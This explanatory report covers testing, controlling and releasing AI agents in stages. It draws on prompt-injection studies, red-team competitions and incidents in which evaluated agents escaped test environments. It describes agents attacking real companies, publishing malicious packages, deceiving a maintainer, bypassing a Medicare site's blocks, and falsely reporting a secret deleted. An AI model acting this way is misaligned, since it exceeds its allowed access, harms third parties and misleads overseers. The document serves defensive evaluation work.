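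In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended giving agents only the permissions their approved tasks need and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Narrower permissions limit the damage from wrong targets and unchecked authority, the two most common causes of real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI collection. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to have a person review, approve and monitor what an agent does. Someone who did this for every command would soon be in the same position as the testers who had already seen 50 requests. The advice works better alongside the agency's advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks, which leaves fewer actions that need approval.

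### Controls for the support agent

The company can now choose controls for each of the support agent's powers.

| Power | Controls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading customer records | A read-only key, and a query tool restricted to the ticket's customer | No ticket requires deletion or another customer's record |
| Issuing refunds | One refund per order, $200 each and $5,000 a day, with a four-hour delay | These limits hold even if the model is wrong or an attacker controls it |
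| Issuing large refunds | An employee approves refunds above $100 | A few decisions a day get proper attention |
| Sending email | Only to the address on the customer's record | An injected address cannot receive data |
| Tracking parcels | Approval by hash, and only the parcel number goes to the courier | A changed tool needs a new approval, and the server has little to steal |
| Everything else | A warning when two customers share a name, and tickets marked as untrusted | Both cost almost nothing |

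Most of these controls are fixed limits in ordinary code and don't depend on recognising harmful requests by their wording. The restriction on email is a simple form of data-flow tracking. It needs no labels, because the tool takes the address from the customer's record and ignores any address the model supplies. The company must also stop the agent from changing the address on record in response to a ticket, or an attacker could change it and then request the data.

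The approval threshold determines how many refunds employees have to review. Suppose the agent issues 100 refunds a day and eight of them exceed $100. An employee who spends three minutes on each of those eight needs 24 minutes a day, compared with about 33 hours for reviewing every conversation. The threshold has to apply to a customer's total over a period such as a month, because a fraudster could otherwise ask for several refunds of $90. The company can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting an obviously wrong request, as in the study with coding testers.

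CaMeL would be a poor choice here, both because of its results on AgentDyn and because it writes its program from a request it assumes is trusted. The support agent's requests come from customers, who may be attackers. The company could instead write a fixed procedure for each common type of ticket. A refund procedure would look up the order, check the refund rules and submit the payment, and the model would only classify the ticket and draft the reply. Unusual tickets would go to an employee. The company would lose some of the flexibility it bought the agent for, so this makes most sense for refunds, where money is at stake.

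These controls will still block some legitimate requests. A customer who has lost access to her old email account can't receive a reply until an employee verifies her identity, and the agent won't answer someone who asks about a gift another person ordered. The company should count such cases, because if there are many, staff will be tempted to loosen the controls.

Some harm remains possible. A customer who lies about a broken kettle can still get $38, and a group of fraudsters could use up the $5,000 daily cap with 50 refunds of $100 that no employee has to approve. An employee could also pay a supplier relying only on the agent's output, so the company needs a payment rule that applies with or without an agent, such as calling the supplier on a number already on file.

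## Why demonstrations understate the risk

Suppose the support agent, with its new controls in place, handles 20 tickets in front of the company's managers and makes no mistakes. The managers have learned that it can do the job, but little about how often it will harm someone. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that one counterexample proves a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes a great deal of evidence.

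A demonstration usually consists of a few runs in a clean environment. Any attacks it includes were written beforehand, and it covers only the kinds of failure its designers thought of. Each of these limits can hide part of the risk.

### Too few runs

If an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, it gets through one run safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, it gets through *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of seeing a failure:

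*Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

Suppose the support agent fails in 0.05% of runs, or one in 2,000.

| Runs | Equivalent to | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The demonstration | 1% |
| 200 | A longer trial | 10% |
| 2,000 | One day in production | 63% |
| 14,000 | One week in production | 99.9% |

This agent would harm about one customer a day, yet it would pass the demonstration 99 times out of 100. A perfect agent would pass every time, so a pass hardly helps the managers tell the two apart.

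The formula assumes that runs fail independently, which is often wrong because many runs can meet the same hazard. Suppose the courier's server reports wrong delivery dates on one day in 100, and 5% of that day's runs end in a wrong refund. The average failure rate is still 0.05%, but all the failures now fall on that one day, which has about 100 wrong refunds. The chance of a failure on any given day drops from 63% to about 1%. Adding more test runs on a day when the dates are correct wouldn't help, since all of them would pass.

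Agent failures probably cluster on particular inputs. Wang and colleagues reran 208 decisions in which models had acted harmfully, and only 14 were slips that the model seldom made again. A team therefore learns much less from running one harmless ticket 20 times than from running 20 different tickets.

An average can also hide the failures that matter most. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks for agents that do security work typically report a single run or a mean score, although the same agent can produce a secure solution in one run and a vulnerable one in the next. The paper recommends running each task several times and reporting the worst result, the variance and the frequency of security-critical failures. The support agent's team would want the same detail, because an average counts a refund that is $1 short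 and a leaked customer record as one failure each.

### Clean settings

Developers usually build a demonstration from scratch, while a production system contains years of other people's work.

| | In a demonstration | In a recorded incident |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Developers have just created them | Alexey Grigorev's agent used an old state file, so a clean-up command covered his live platform |
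| Database | It holds sample data | SaaStr's development work and live site shared one database |
| Permissions | Developers issue keys for the occasion | PocketOS's agent found an old token that opened the whole hosting account |

The matched controls in ROGUE-AI resemble a demonstration because they lack the hazard. Models caused almost no harm in them, so a company that tested only the controls would have concluded that its agent was safe.

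In production, an agent meets a given hazard only some of the time, so two numbers determine how often that hazard leads to harm:

*Harm rate in production = share of runs that meet the hazard × harm rate when they do*

Suppose one ticket in 500 comes from a customer who shares a name with another, and the support agent refunds the wrong customer in a quarter of those cases. That gives the 0.05% failure rate in the table. Twenty ordinary tickets have a 4% chance of including such a customer, and developers who pick tidy examples may never include one. If all 20 tickets involved shared names, the chance of seeing at least one wrong refund would be 99.7%.

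### Two weeks with live agents

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in a less tidy setting, each on its own virtual machine with email, chat, lasting memory and a shell. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes 11 cases in which something went wrong.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent she didn't own to keep a password secret, then to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. When she pressed it, the agent reset its own mail program, lost access to its email and reported that the secret had been deleted. The owner could still read the message on the mail provider's website. A demonstration with a complete set of tools would have missed this failure, and so would a test that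 relied on the agent's report.

In another case, an agent refused to give a researcher the social security number in one of its owner's emails. When asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. A tester who tried only the direct question would have recorded a pass. Several researchers also failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them succeeded.

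Some problems took time to develop. One researcher persuaded an agent to save a link to a document that outsiders could edit to change the agent's behaviour later. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. Other agents responded to brief requests by starting background processes with no end point. A one-session demonstration would end before most of these problems had much effect.

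The agents also resisted many attacks. One rejected hidden instructions in encoded text and images, along with more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Two others ignored an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor controlled the owner's chat account. Their decision was right but their method was poor, because they checked the claim by asking that same chat account. A test that scores only the outcome would count this as a success.

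These cases show what can go wrong in such a setting, but not how often it does, because Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates and did not document every unsuccessful attempt.

### How companies restrict deployed agents

Most companies don't give their agents that much freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use.

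In the survey, 68% of deployed systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use a predefined workflow, and the only team that lets its agent explore freely does so inside a sandbox. One company's agent investigates outages and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Other teams check an agent's changes in a sandbox first, or give the agent the same permissions as its user.

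These restrictions address several of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* but leave others possible. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data, which even a read-only agent could disclose. A ten-step limit doesn't guarantee safety either, since the support agent's kettle refund took only three tool calls.

The study also suggests that many teams know little about their agents' rare failures. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. Some mistakes take a long time to appear. The errors of an AI agent used in insurance, for example, may show up only as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients, so its output could look correct throughout a demonstration.

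Pan and colleagues drew their sample largely from their professional networks, and the teams described their own systems. The researchers warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The restrictions may be less common among companies that would not agree to an interview.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A demonstration of a security product often replays a list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who could change their methods. Some address prompt injection, and others address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

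In the automated attacks, a program proposes text, tries it on the protected model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. Many successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step needed to complete the user's task, so a defence that reminds the model of that task doesn't help much against them.

| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
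|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and flags tool calls that appear both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

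A company shouldn't base its plans on the success rates of the AgentDojo benchmark's fixed attacks, which were as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign.

More than 500 people entered a contest to attack some of the same defences. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

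The high success rates are for attackers with ample computing power and many tries, so they don't mean that 95% of single attempts would work. The search attack on detectors also had access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They mainly advise developers to try hard to break their own defences, because a test can show that a defence fails but can't prove that it is robust.

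### What public competitions found

Two large competitions measured how often people succeed in attacking agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the earlier one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later one, which tested only indirect injection.

| | *Security Challenges* | Dziemian and colleagues |
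|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the later competition, participants placed text in an email, file or web page that an agent would read during an ordinary task. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, the attacker's text had to make an email assistant mark an urgent message as read and omit it from its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Someone who read only the replies in a demonstration would have missed these attacks.

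All 13 models proved vulnerable. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who can keep trying has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts were independent, that chance would be 39% after 100 attempts at the lower rate and 59% after ten attempts at the higher rate. Real attempts aren't independent, and the averages combine novices with experts. A few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results, so a skilled attacker would probably need fewer tries.

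The attackers showed little sign of running out of ideas. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Some strategies also worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

*Security Challenges* reports the effect of repeated attempts on a subset of the earlier challenge. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the share was close to 100% for most models. The 3.4% in the table is much lower because it counts individual attempts, while these rates count behaviours on which at least one attempt worked.

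The models in both competitions date from 2025 or earlier, and vendors have since released successors. The evidence on newer models is mixed. In ROGUE-AI, some models resisted injected instructions far better than others, but the attack text was fixed. All 720 injections against Claude Code with its automatic reviewer on failed, which is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% per attempt. Neither result shows how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed against a particular company's agent.

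### Benchmarks that age

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative once it is public, because vendors can train models on the published examples and attackers move on to others. A falling success rate may mean that models have become safer in general, or only that they handle those examples better. The twelve published exploits in ROGUE-AI caused harm in 2 of 180 runs, and either explanation could account for that result.

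Abdelnabi and colleagues note that security researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years. They compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed, so that results remain comparable over time, and regularly replacing the rest. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter through further competitions.

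A company's demonstration also becomes outdated. Pan and colleagues report that a newer model can break an agent's existing workflow, and that some teams keep older models running for this reason. The support agent's 20 successful tickets are evidence about the model, instructions and tools it had that day. If the vendor replaces the model or the courier changes its server, the managers can't assume the result still applies.

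### Failures outside the test

A test can also miss a whole class of failures. Kumar and colleagues compared the Agent Incident Registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. Every case puts an attacker's instruction in a tool's reply.

The Registry sorts incidents by attack surface, the part of a system directly involved. InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of its 12 surfaces: 434 involve workplace assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. None involves the other nine, which include MCP servers, skills, memory stores and multi-agent systems. Every InjecAgent case also involves an attacker, whereas the Registry includes 92 failures that don't.

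An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 cases and still delete a production database by mistake. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing for such failures by varying the agent's workload, permissions, environment state and means of recovery, without adding hostile text.

The audit covered only one benchmark, InjecAgent, and matching its tools to surfaces took some judgement. But narrow benchmarks are common. Shahriar and colleagues' survey found that researchers have heavily tested attacks through user requests and tool replies but have barely studied messages between agents. AgentDojo includes ordinary tasks, but all 629 of its security cases involve an attacker. The AgentHarm benchmark tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests from its own user, so it doesn't measure mistakes on legitimate requests.

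### When demonstrations overstate the risk

A demonstration of an attack can instead overstate the risk. It may exploit a flaw that the vendor has since fixed, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, or depend on an old or weak model, as some of the ROGUE-AI replications did.

Unrealistic permissions can have an even larger effect. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had unrestricted shells, sometimes with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. Kodathala tried attacks based on that study on 15 models, and none succeeded once his gateway checked each tool call. He was testing his own gateway in only a few scenarios, but the result suggests that some of the danger came from what the agents were allowed to do.

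Researchers also give attackers advantages that few real attackers have. Participants in the later competition could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. The bound excludes attackers who adapt over several turns, so it isn't a limit on the overall risk.

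Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could probably fix, such as a missing email tool, from those that may require a different kind of system, such as a model's inability to reliably tell instructions from data. A company can discount a demonstrated attack if it has removed the condition the attack needs and confirmed the removal. The test agent's broad permissions alone aren't a good reason to discount an attack, because many people run OpenClaw with similar permissions, and PocketOS's agent found a powerful token that nobody had meant to give it.

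The case against attack demonstrations is therefore strongest for a specific exploit on a well-restricted agent. It does not make a product demonstration in which an agent handled 20 prepared tickets well any more reassuring, because patching an exploit or tightening permissions does not test the agent on the runs and hazards that the demonstration left out.

### The comparison that would settle the gap

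To measure the gap, researchers would need to compare the same agent's harm rate in a demonstration and in production. They would measure it first on the company's prepared tasks, then release the agent unchanged and measure it again on a random sample of live runs. Both times, they would judge harm from the final state of the database, mailbox or payment account. The companies would have to agree to publish before seeing the results, since otherwise those with bad results could withhold them.

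Researchers could also test where the gap comes from by running the live tickets in the clean demonstration environment and the prepared tickets in a copy of the production environment. If harm rose mainly with the live tickets, the prepared ones were too easy. If it rose mainly in the production copy, old files and permissions would be the likelier cause. Attacks need a separate test, with a fixed budget for people who can adapt their attacks, because an ordinary sample of live runs may contain none.

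Existing studies cover only parts of this comparison. ROGUE-AI measures how often models cause harm once they encounter a hazard, but not how often they encounter one. The competitions count attack attempts by invited participants, and the Registry does not count runs.

The time needed to check runs is one likely reason nobody has filled the gap. At a failure rate of 0.05%, researchers would have to check about 20,000 live runs to find ten failures. The support agent completes that many in ten days, but a person checking one run per minute would need about 333 hours. Ordinary code could do much of the checking, for example by comparing each refund with the order and each email address with the customer's record. People would still have to review the cases that code can't judge, such as an email that describes a refund policy the company doesn't have.

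## Testing an agent and releasing it in stages

The company can narrow the gap between demonstration and deployment before it gives the support agent any real power. It can include known hazards in its tests, run the agent often enough to estimate the remaining risk, and then grant one power at a time.

### Turning a hazard into a test

Some of the hazards appear in incident records, such as SaaStr's shared database and the stray token at PocketOS. Others are specific to the company, and the staff who handled refunds before the agent did can probably name a dozen.

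Suppose the team starts with customers who share a name.

1. Build a copy of the system with invented records. Two customers named Maria Lopez have each bought a kettle, and one of them writes in. Tools keep their ordinary names, because a name that hints at the failure would tell the model what the test is about.
2. Build a matched control in which the second customer has a different name and everything else stays the same.
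3. Check the test with a script that refunds the first Maria Lopez it finds. The script should pay the wrong customer in the first copy and the right one in the control.
4. Run the product that customers will get, with the same model version, instructions, tools, approval settings and permissions. The credentials should allow exactly what the live ones allow, but work only on the copy.
5. Reset the copy and repeat, both with the hazard and without it.
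6. Judge harm from the payment ledger, customer records, sent mail and network log. Record separately whether the agent finished the task.

Recording finished tasks separately matters because an agent that gives up on a task does no harm and so can appear safe. If Wang and colleagues had counted the empty replies from Anthropic's safety filter as clean runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have looked safer than it was.

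A clean result can also mean that the test is faulty. Wang and colleagues ran each replication with an inexpensive model told to follow every instruction it encountered. Its runs indicated a problem in 44 of the 51 replications where the main models caused no harm, but in only 6 of the 55 where they did cause harm. If an agent told to follow every instruction causes no harm, the team should read the transcripts before calling its own agent safe.

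The support agent's query tool returns only the ticket's customer, so the shared name may never lead to a wrong refund. That result would show that the restriction works, but not how the model would behave without it. The team can test that with the restriction off in a second set of runs.

### Shipped products and the cost of an audit

Wang and colleagues ran each of the ten replications in Codex CLI and Claude Code three times, with approval prompts off, so nobody could step in.

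| | Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs with the hazard | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Harmful runs, same model in the simple program | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Harmful runs in the control | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Control tasks completed | 22 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

All six harmful runs in the two products came from the incident with the iCloud placeholders. Each product failed every time on that hazard and never on the other nine, so an average of 10% describes neither product well. A team should report its results for each hazard separately, which also shows what it has to fix.

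Both products stopped to ask for permission in the Replit replication, but in production an employee might grant it. The team should therefore also test what the agent does after approval.

Running all 108 replications on one model costs from $0.54 for GPT-5.6-luna to about $47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at list price. These figures cover model use but not staff time, and building the replications cost more. A company can afford to rerun them whenever it changes the model. If the new model fails to handle a hazard that the old one handled, the company has a reason to delay the change.

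Three runs per test give only a rough idea of how often an agent causes harm. Wang and colleagues repeated 15 replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. In one, an agent edited a wiki without approval in 1 of the 3 original runs and 12 of the 30 later ones. In another, agents disclosed account balances in all 3 original runs but only 20 of the later 30. None of the replications that were harmless in the first three runs caused harm later. That was partly luck, since an agent that causes harm 40% of the time still has a 22% chance of three harmless runs.

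### What clean runs rule out

The chance of *n* clean runs at a failure rate of *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives an upper bound on that rate. A tester can look for the failure rate at which a clean series would be a one-in-20 event, and treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large*

Wang and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard approximation that gives somewhat different bounds.

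| Clean runs | Upper bound from the formula | Upper bound from the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 15 | 18% | 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.06% |

An agent that harms almost one customer in five could still produce fifteen clean runs. On most hazards, each product had only three clean runs, which rule out very little.

The team needs about 6,000 runs without harm to rule out a failure rate of 0.05%, which is about one failure a day for the support agent. With the Wilson interval, it needs 7,700. If one of the 6,000 runs ends in harm, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.08%. If the team then fixes the fault, it has to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

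The runs in the ROGUE-AI study cost about two cents each on average, so 6,000 would cost around $100. It is much harder to make the runs representative than to pay for them, and the bound doesn't apply to production unless they are representative. The formula assumes that each run is an independent draw from the tickets the agent will receive, and this assumption can easily fail in several ways.

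- Running 20 tickets 300 times each gives 6,000 runs but covers only 20 situations.
- Three consecutive days of live tickets also give 6,000 runs, but they have a 97% chance of missing a courier fault that occurs on one day in 100.
- Recorded customers can't reply to what the agent writes, and the recordings predate any fraudster who has learned how the agent works.
- A model may behave differently when it takes its surroundings for a test. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build alignment tests that represent how a system behaves in deployment.

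The company can probably get closest to real conditions by testing the agent on a random sample of the past year's tickets, with the names replaced, and the database records and courier replies as they stood on the date of each ticket. It still needs to test attacks separately.

A team can test for a hazard it already knows about with far fewer runs. If one ticket in 500 involves a shared name, 6,000 ordinary tickets contain about 12 of them. The team can instead run 11 tickets that all involve shared names. If the agent handles all of them correctly, the team has ruled out a 25% failure rate on shared names, which would mean failures on 0.05% of all tickets. This works only for that hazard, and only if the one-in-500 estimate is right. The team still needs the 6,000 ordinary runs to test for hazards that nobody has thought of.

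Some harms are so serious that the company can't run enough tests to show they are rare enough. Suppose it could tolerate one leaked customer record a year, or one in 730,000 conversations. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 2.2 million clean runs. A query tool that can't return another customer's record gives better protection than any test the company could afford.

### Five stages of release

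Releasing the agent in stages provides the missing evidence from real tickets while limiting the harm a mistake can do. The limits and approvals already chosen for the support agent still apply at every stage.

| Stage | What the support agent does | Condition for entering |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Proposes actions on copies of tickets, while staff handle the real ones | No unexplained harm in the hazard tests |
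| Read-only | Looks up the ticket's customer and drafts replies for staff | Four weeks of proposals, with every serious disagreement with staff explained |
| Reversible actions | Issues refunds on 400 tickets a day, and staff check each one before the four-hour delay ends | Two weeks of drafts with no other customer's data in them |
| Capped actions | Pays refunds up to $100 unchecked, to a total of $1,000 a day, and sends email | 300 checked refunds, none of them wrong |
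| Wider use | Handles all 2,000 conversations, with refunds up to $5,000 a day | A month within the caps, and no serious error in a random sample |

During observation, the agent has no live credentials, and code compares its proposals with what staff did. Staff make mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the agent was wrong. Customers receive only the staff's replies, so observation doesn't test how they would respond to the agent's.

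The agent gets read access before it can issue refunds because its drafts go to an employee, who would notice a stranger's address in one. It can't send email until the fourth stage because nobody can take back a sent email.

The team checks 300 refunds because, under the bounds, finding none wrong rules out an error rate above 1%, or one wrong refund a day at full volume. If the agent issues about 100 refunds in 2,000 conversations, 400 tickets a day include about 20 refunds. Checking those takes an hour at three minutes each, and the team reaches 300 in 15 days. Software should pick the 400 tickets at random, since staff might otherwise give the agent the easy ones.

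A good agent can fail this condition, since one that gets only 1 refund in 1,000 wrong has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300 refunds. The team should therefore decide what would send the agent back before anyone is under pressure to launch.

- After a leaked record or an action outside its task, the agent loses its live credentials and returns to observation until the team knows the cause.
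- After a wrong refund, it returns to the previous stage, and the case becomes a new test.
- After a change of model, tool or permission, the team reruns the tests and observes the agent for several days.
- If it reaches a daily cap unexpectedly, refunds stop until someone has explained why.
- If reviewers miss an error that the team planted, the checks from that period don't count.

Each of the agent's powers can move between stages separately, so the agent may issue refunds without approval for months while an employee still approves its emails. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes similar rules, as hypotheses to test, for laboratories that test hacking agents. The rules include automatic stops and renewed authorisation based on evidence. The thresholds for the support agent are also judgements, and a company with larger refunds would choose stricter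 ones.

### When a test reaches real systems

The hazard tests and the observation stage are safe only if the agent can't touch anything real. In 2026 several organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates AI models, discovered that their own tests hadn't met this condition. India's cyber agency, CERT-In, disclosed further cases on behalf of companies it didn't name.

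| Tester | Weak point | What the agents reached or targeted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A software-package service inside the boundary | Hugging Face's production systems |
| Anthropic | A partner's test environment, wrongly believed to be offline | Real organisations' systems, in four incidents |
| Google | An unintended internet connection | Three organisations' systems |
| AISI | Internet access granted on purpose, without live monitoring | An open-source project and the people who maintain it |
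| Companies that reported to CERT-In | Not public | Business records of several Indian organisations |

OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the company's package service. OpenAI had left the service open to them even for tasks without internet access. Earlier warning signs included agents using the service to exchange messages in May and compromising it before an outage in early July, according to OpenAI. Raftari adds that monitoring caught agents scanning the network on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. According to Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation that examined the incident, the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

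Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, so it didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach real systems. In one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs the model attacked that company and took credentials. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

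A search of test logs can miss incidents if it doesn't cover all the logs. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and reported three incidents in July. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, whose outputs indicated that they took the targets to be simulated. It later found that the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real. When researchers edited the record of the malicious-package run to make that evidence clearer, Claude Mythos 5, the model in that run, still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an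 independent investigation, which could change the explanation again.

In a rebuilt version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because it was, the result is weak evidence of how they would behave on a real network.

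Google's case resembles Anthropic's. Irregular ran the evaluation in May, and one fictional target again had a real company's name. The agent guessed one password and found other credentials that were public. Google said that the agent stopped in all three cases, though by then it had gained access. Raftari found no technical report from Google, so the account rests on statements to the press.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. A faulty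 prompt had led some agents to believe that they could solve the task only by leaving its scope, but others left the scope despite correct instructions. Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

CERT-In said in its 15 October advisory that agents under evaluation read personal and confidential data through credentials that organisations had left exposed (Aryan, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*). It did not name the AI companies or the victims, so some of these cases may overlap with the others.

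### Keeping the support agent's tests contained

The laboratories had told their agents to hack and had switched off safeguards that customers get. Much the same precautions apply to a refund agent, although it is unlikely to attack anyone. Its tests are more likely to reach the real world through a live payment key that someone forgot to replace, or through sample records that contain customers' real email addresses.

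1. Block every outgoing connection except those on a short list, and confirm before each batch that the test machine can't reach an outside address. The prompt is no substitute, since Anthropic's models had instructions that described an offline network.
2. Use invented credentials, and put every test customer's email address on a domain reserved for examples. A made-up company name may belong to someone.
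3. Treat each permitted service as part of the boundary. The test machine can install software from a fixed, read-only copy.
4. Plant a canary, such as a fake key that no honest run would need. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend such hidden values because their use shows that an agent has gone where it shouldn't.
5. Check that the agent can complete the task with what it has, and let it report that it is stuck.
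6. Delete accounts, files and saved notes after each run.
7. Watch the runs live, with software that can stop them.

According to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, CERT-In gives laboratories similar advice on network access, credentials and monitoring. CERT-In also advises companies that deploy agents to give each run its own short-lived, limited identity.

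Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a test environment for hacking agents has to be more secure than the target, because otherwise the environment is easier to break than the target. They suggest having an agent try to break out with a fixed budget, such as $10,000, and treating the environment as secure enough if the agent fails. A company testing a refund agent could spend far less.

Live monitoring matters because an organisation may not detect an agent's access to its systems. None of the Indian organisations had detected the access, and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by its July report.

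## Detecting, containing and reporting an incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent read non-public files on a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't discover this until August. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, found out from an email in September.

During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble finding the figure. According to OpenAI, whose account IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, the agent then found a way into the non-public part of the service, where it read system information and source code while still looking for the answer.

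Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

### When OpenAI knew

The dates up to 15 September come from emails and messages that the government released to parliament in November and that Information Age reported on in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

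| Date (Australian eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gets into the statistics site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September, 6pm | The agency takes the site offline after confirming the flaw |
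| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

Some reports date the access to 18 June, because it was still 18 June in the United States. Reports of a three-month delay count from the access itself. OpenAI said in its statement that it discovered the incident in mid-August, and the released documents show that its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI therefore knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told the agency. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

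The email then went unread for a day and a half, and the site stayed online for another four days. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had treated the incident as a technical matter and, in hindsight, should have contacted officials directly (Cumhuriyet, *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* ["OpenAI will work to regain broken trust in Australia"], citing the Guardian). He also said that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman (2026), *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

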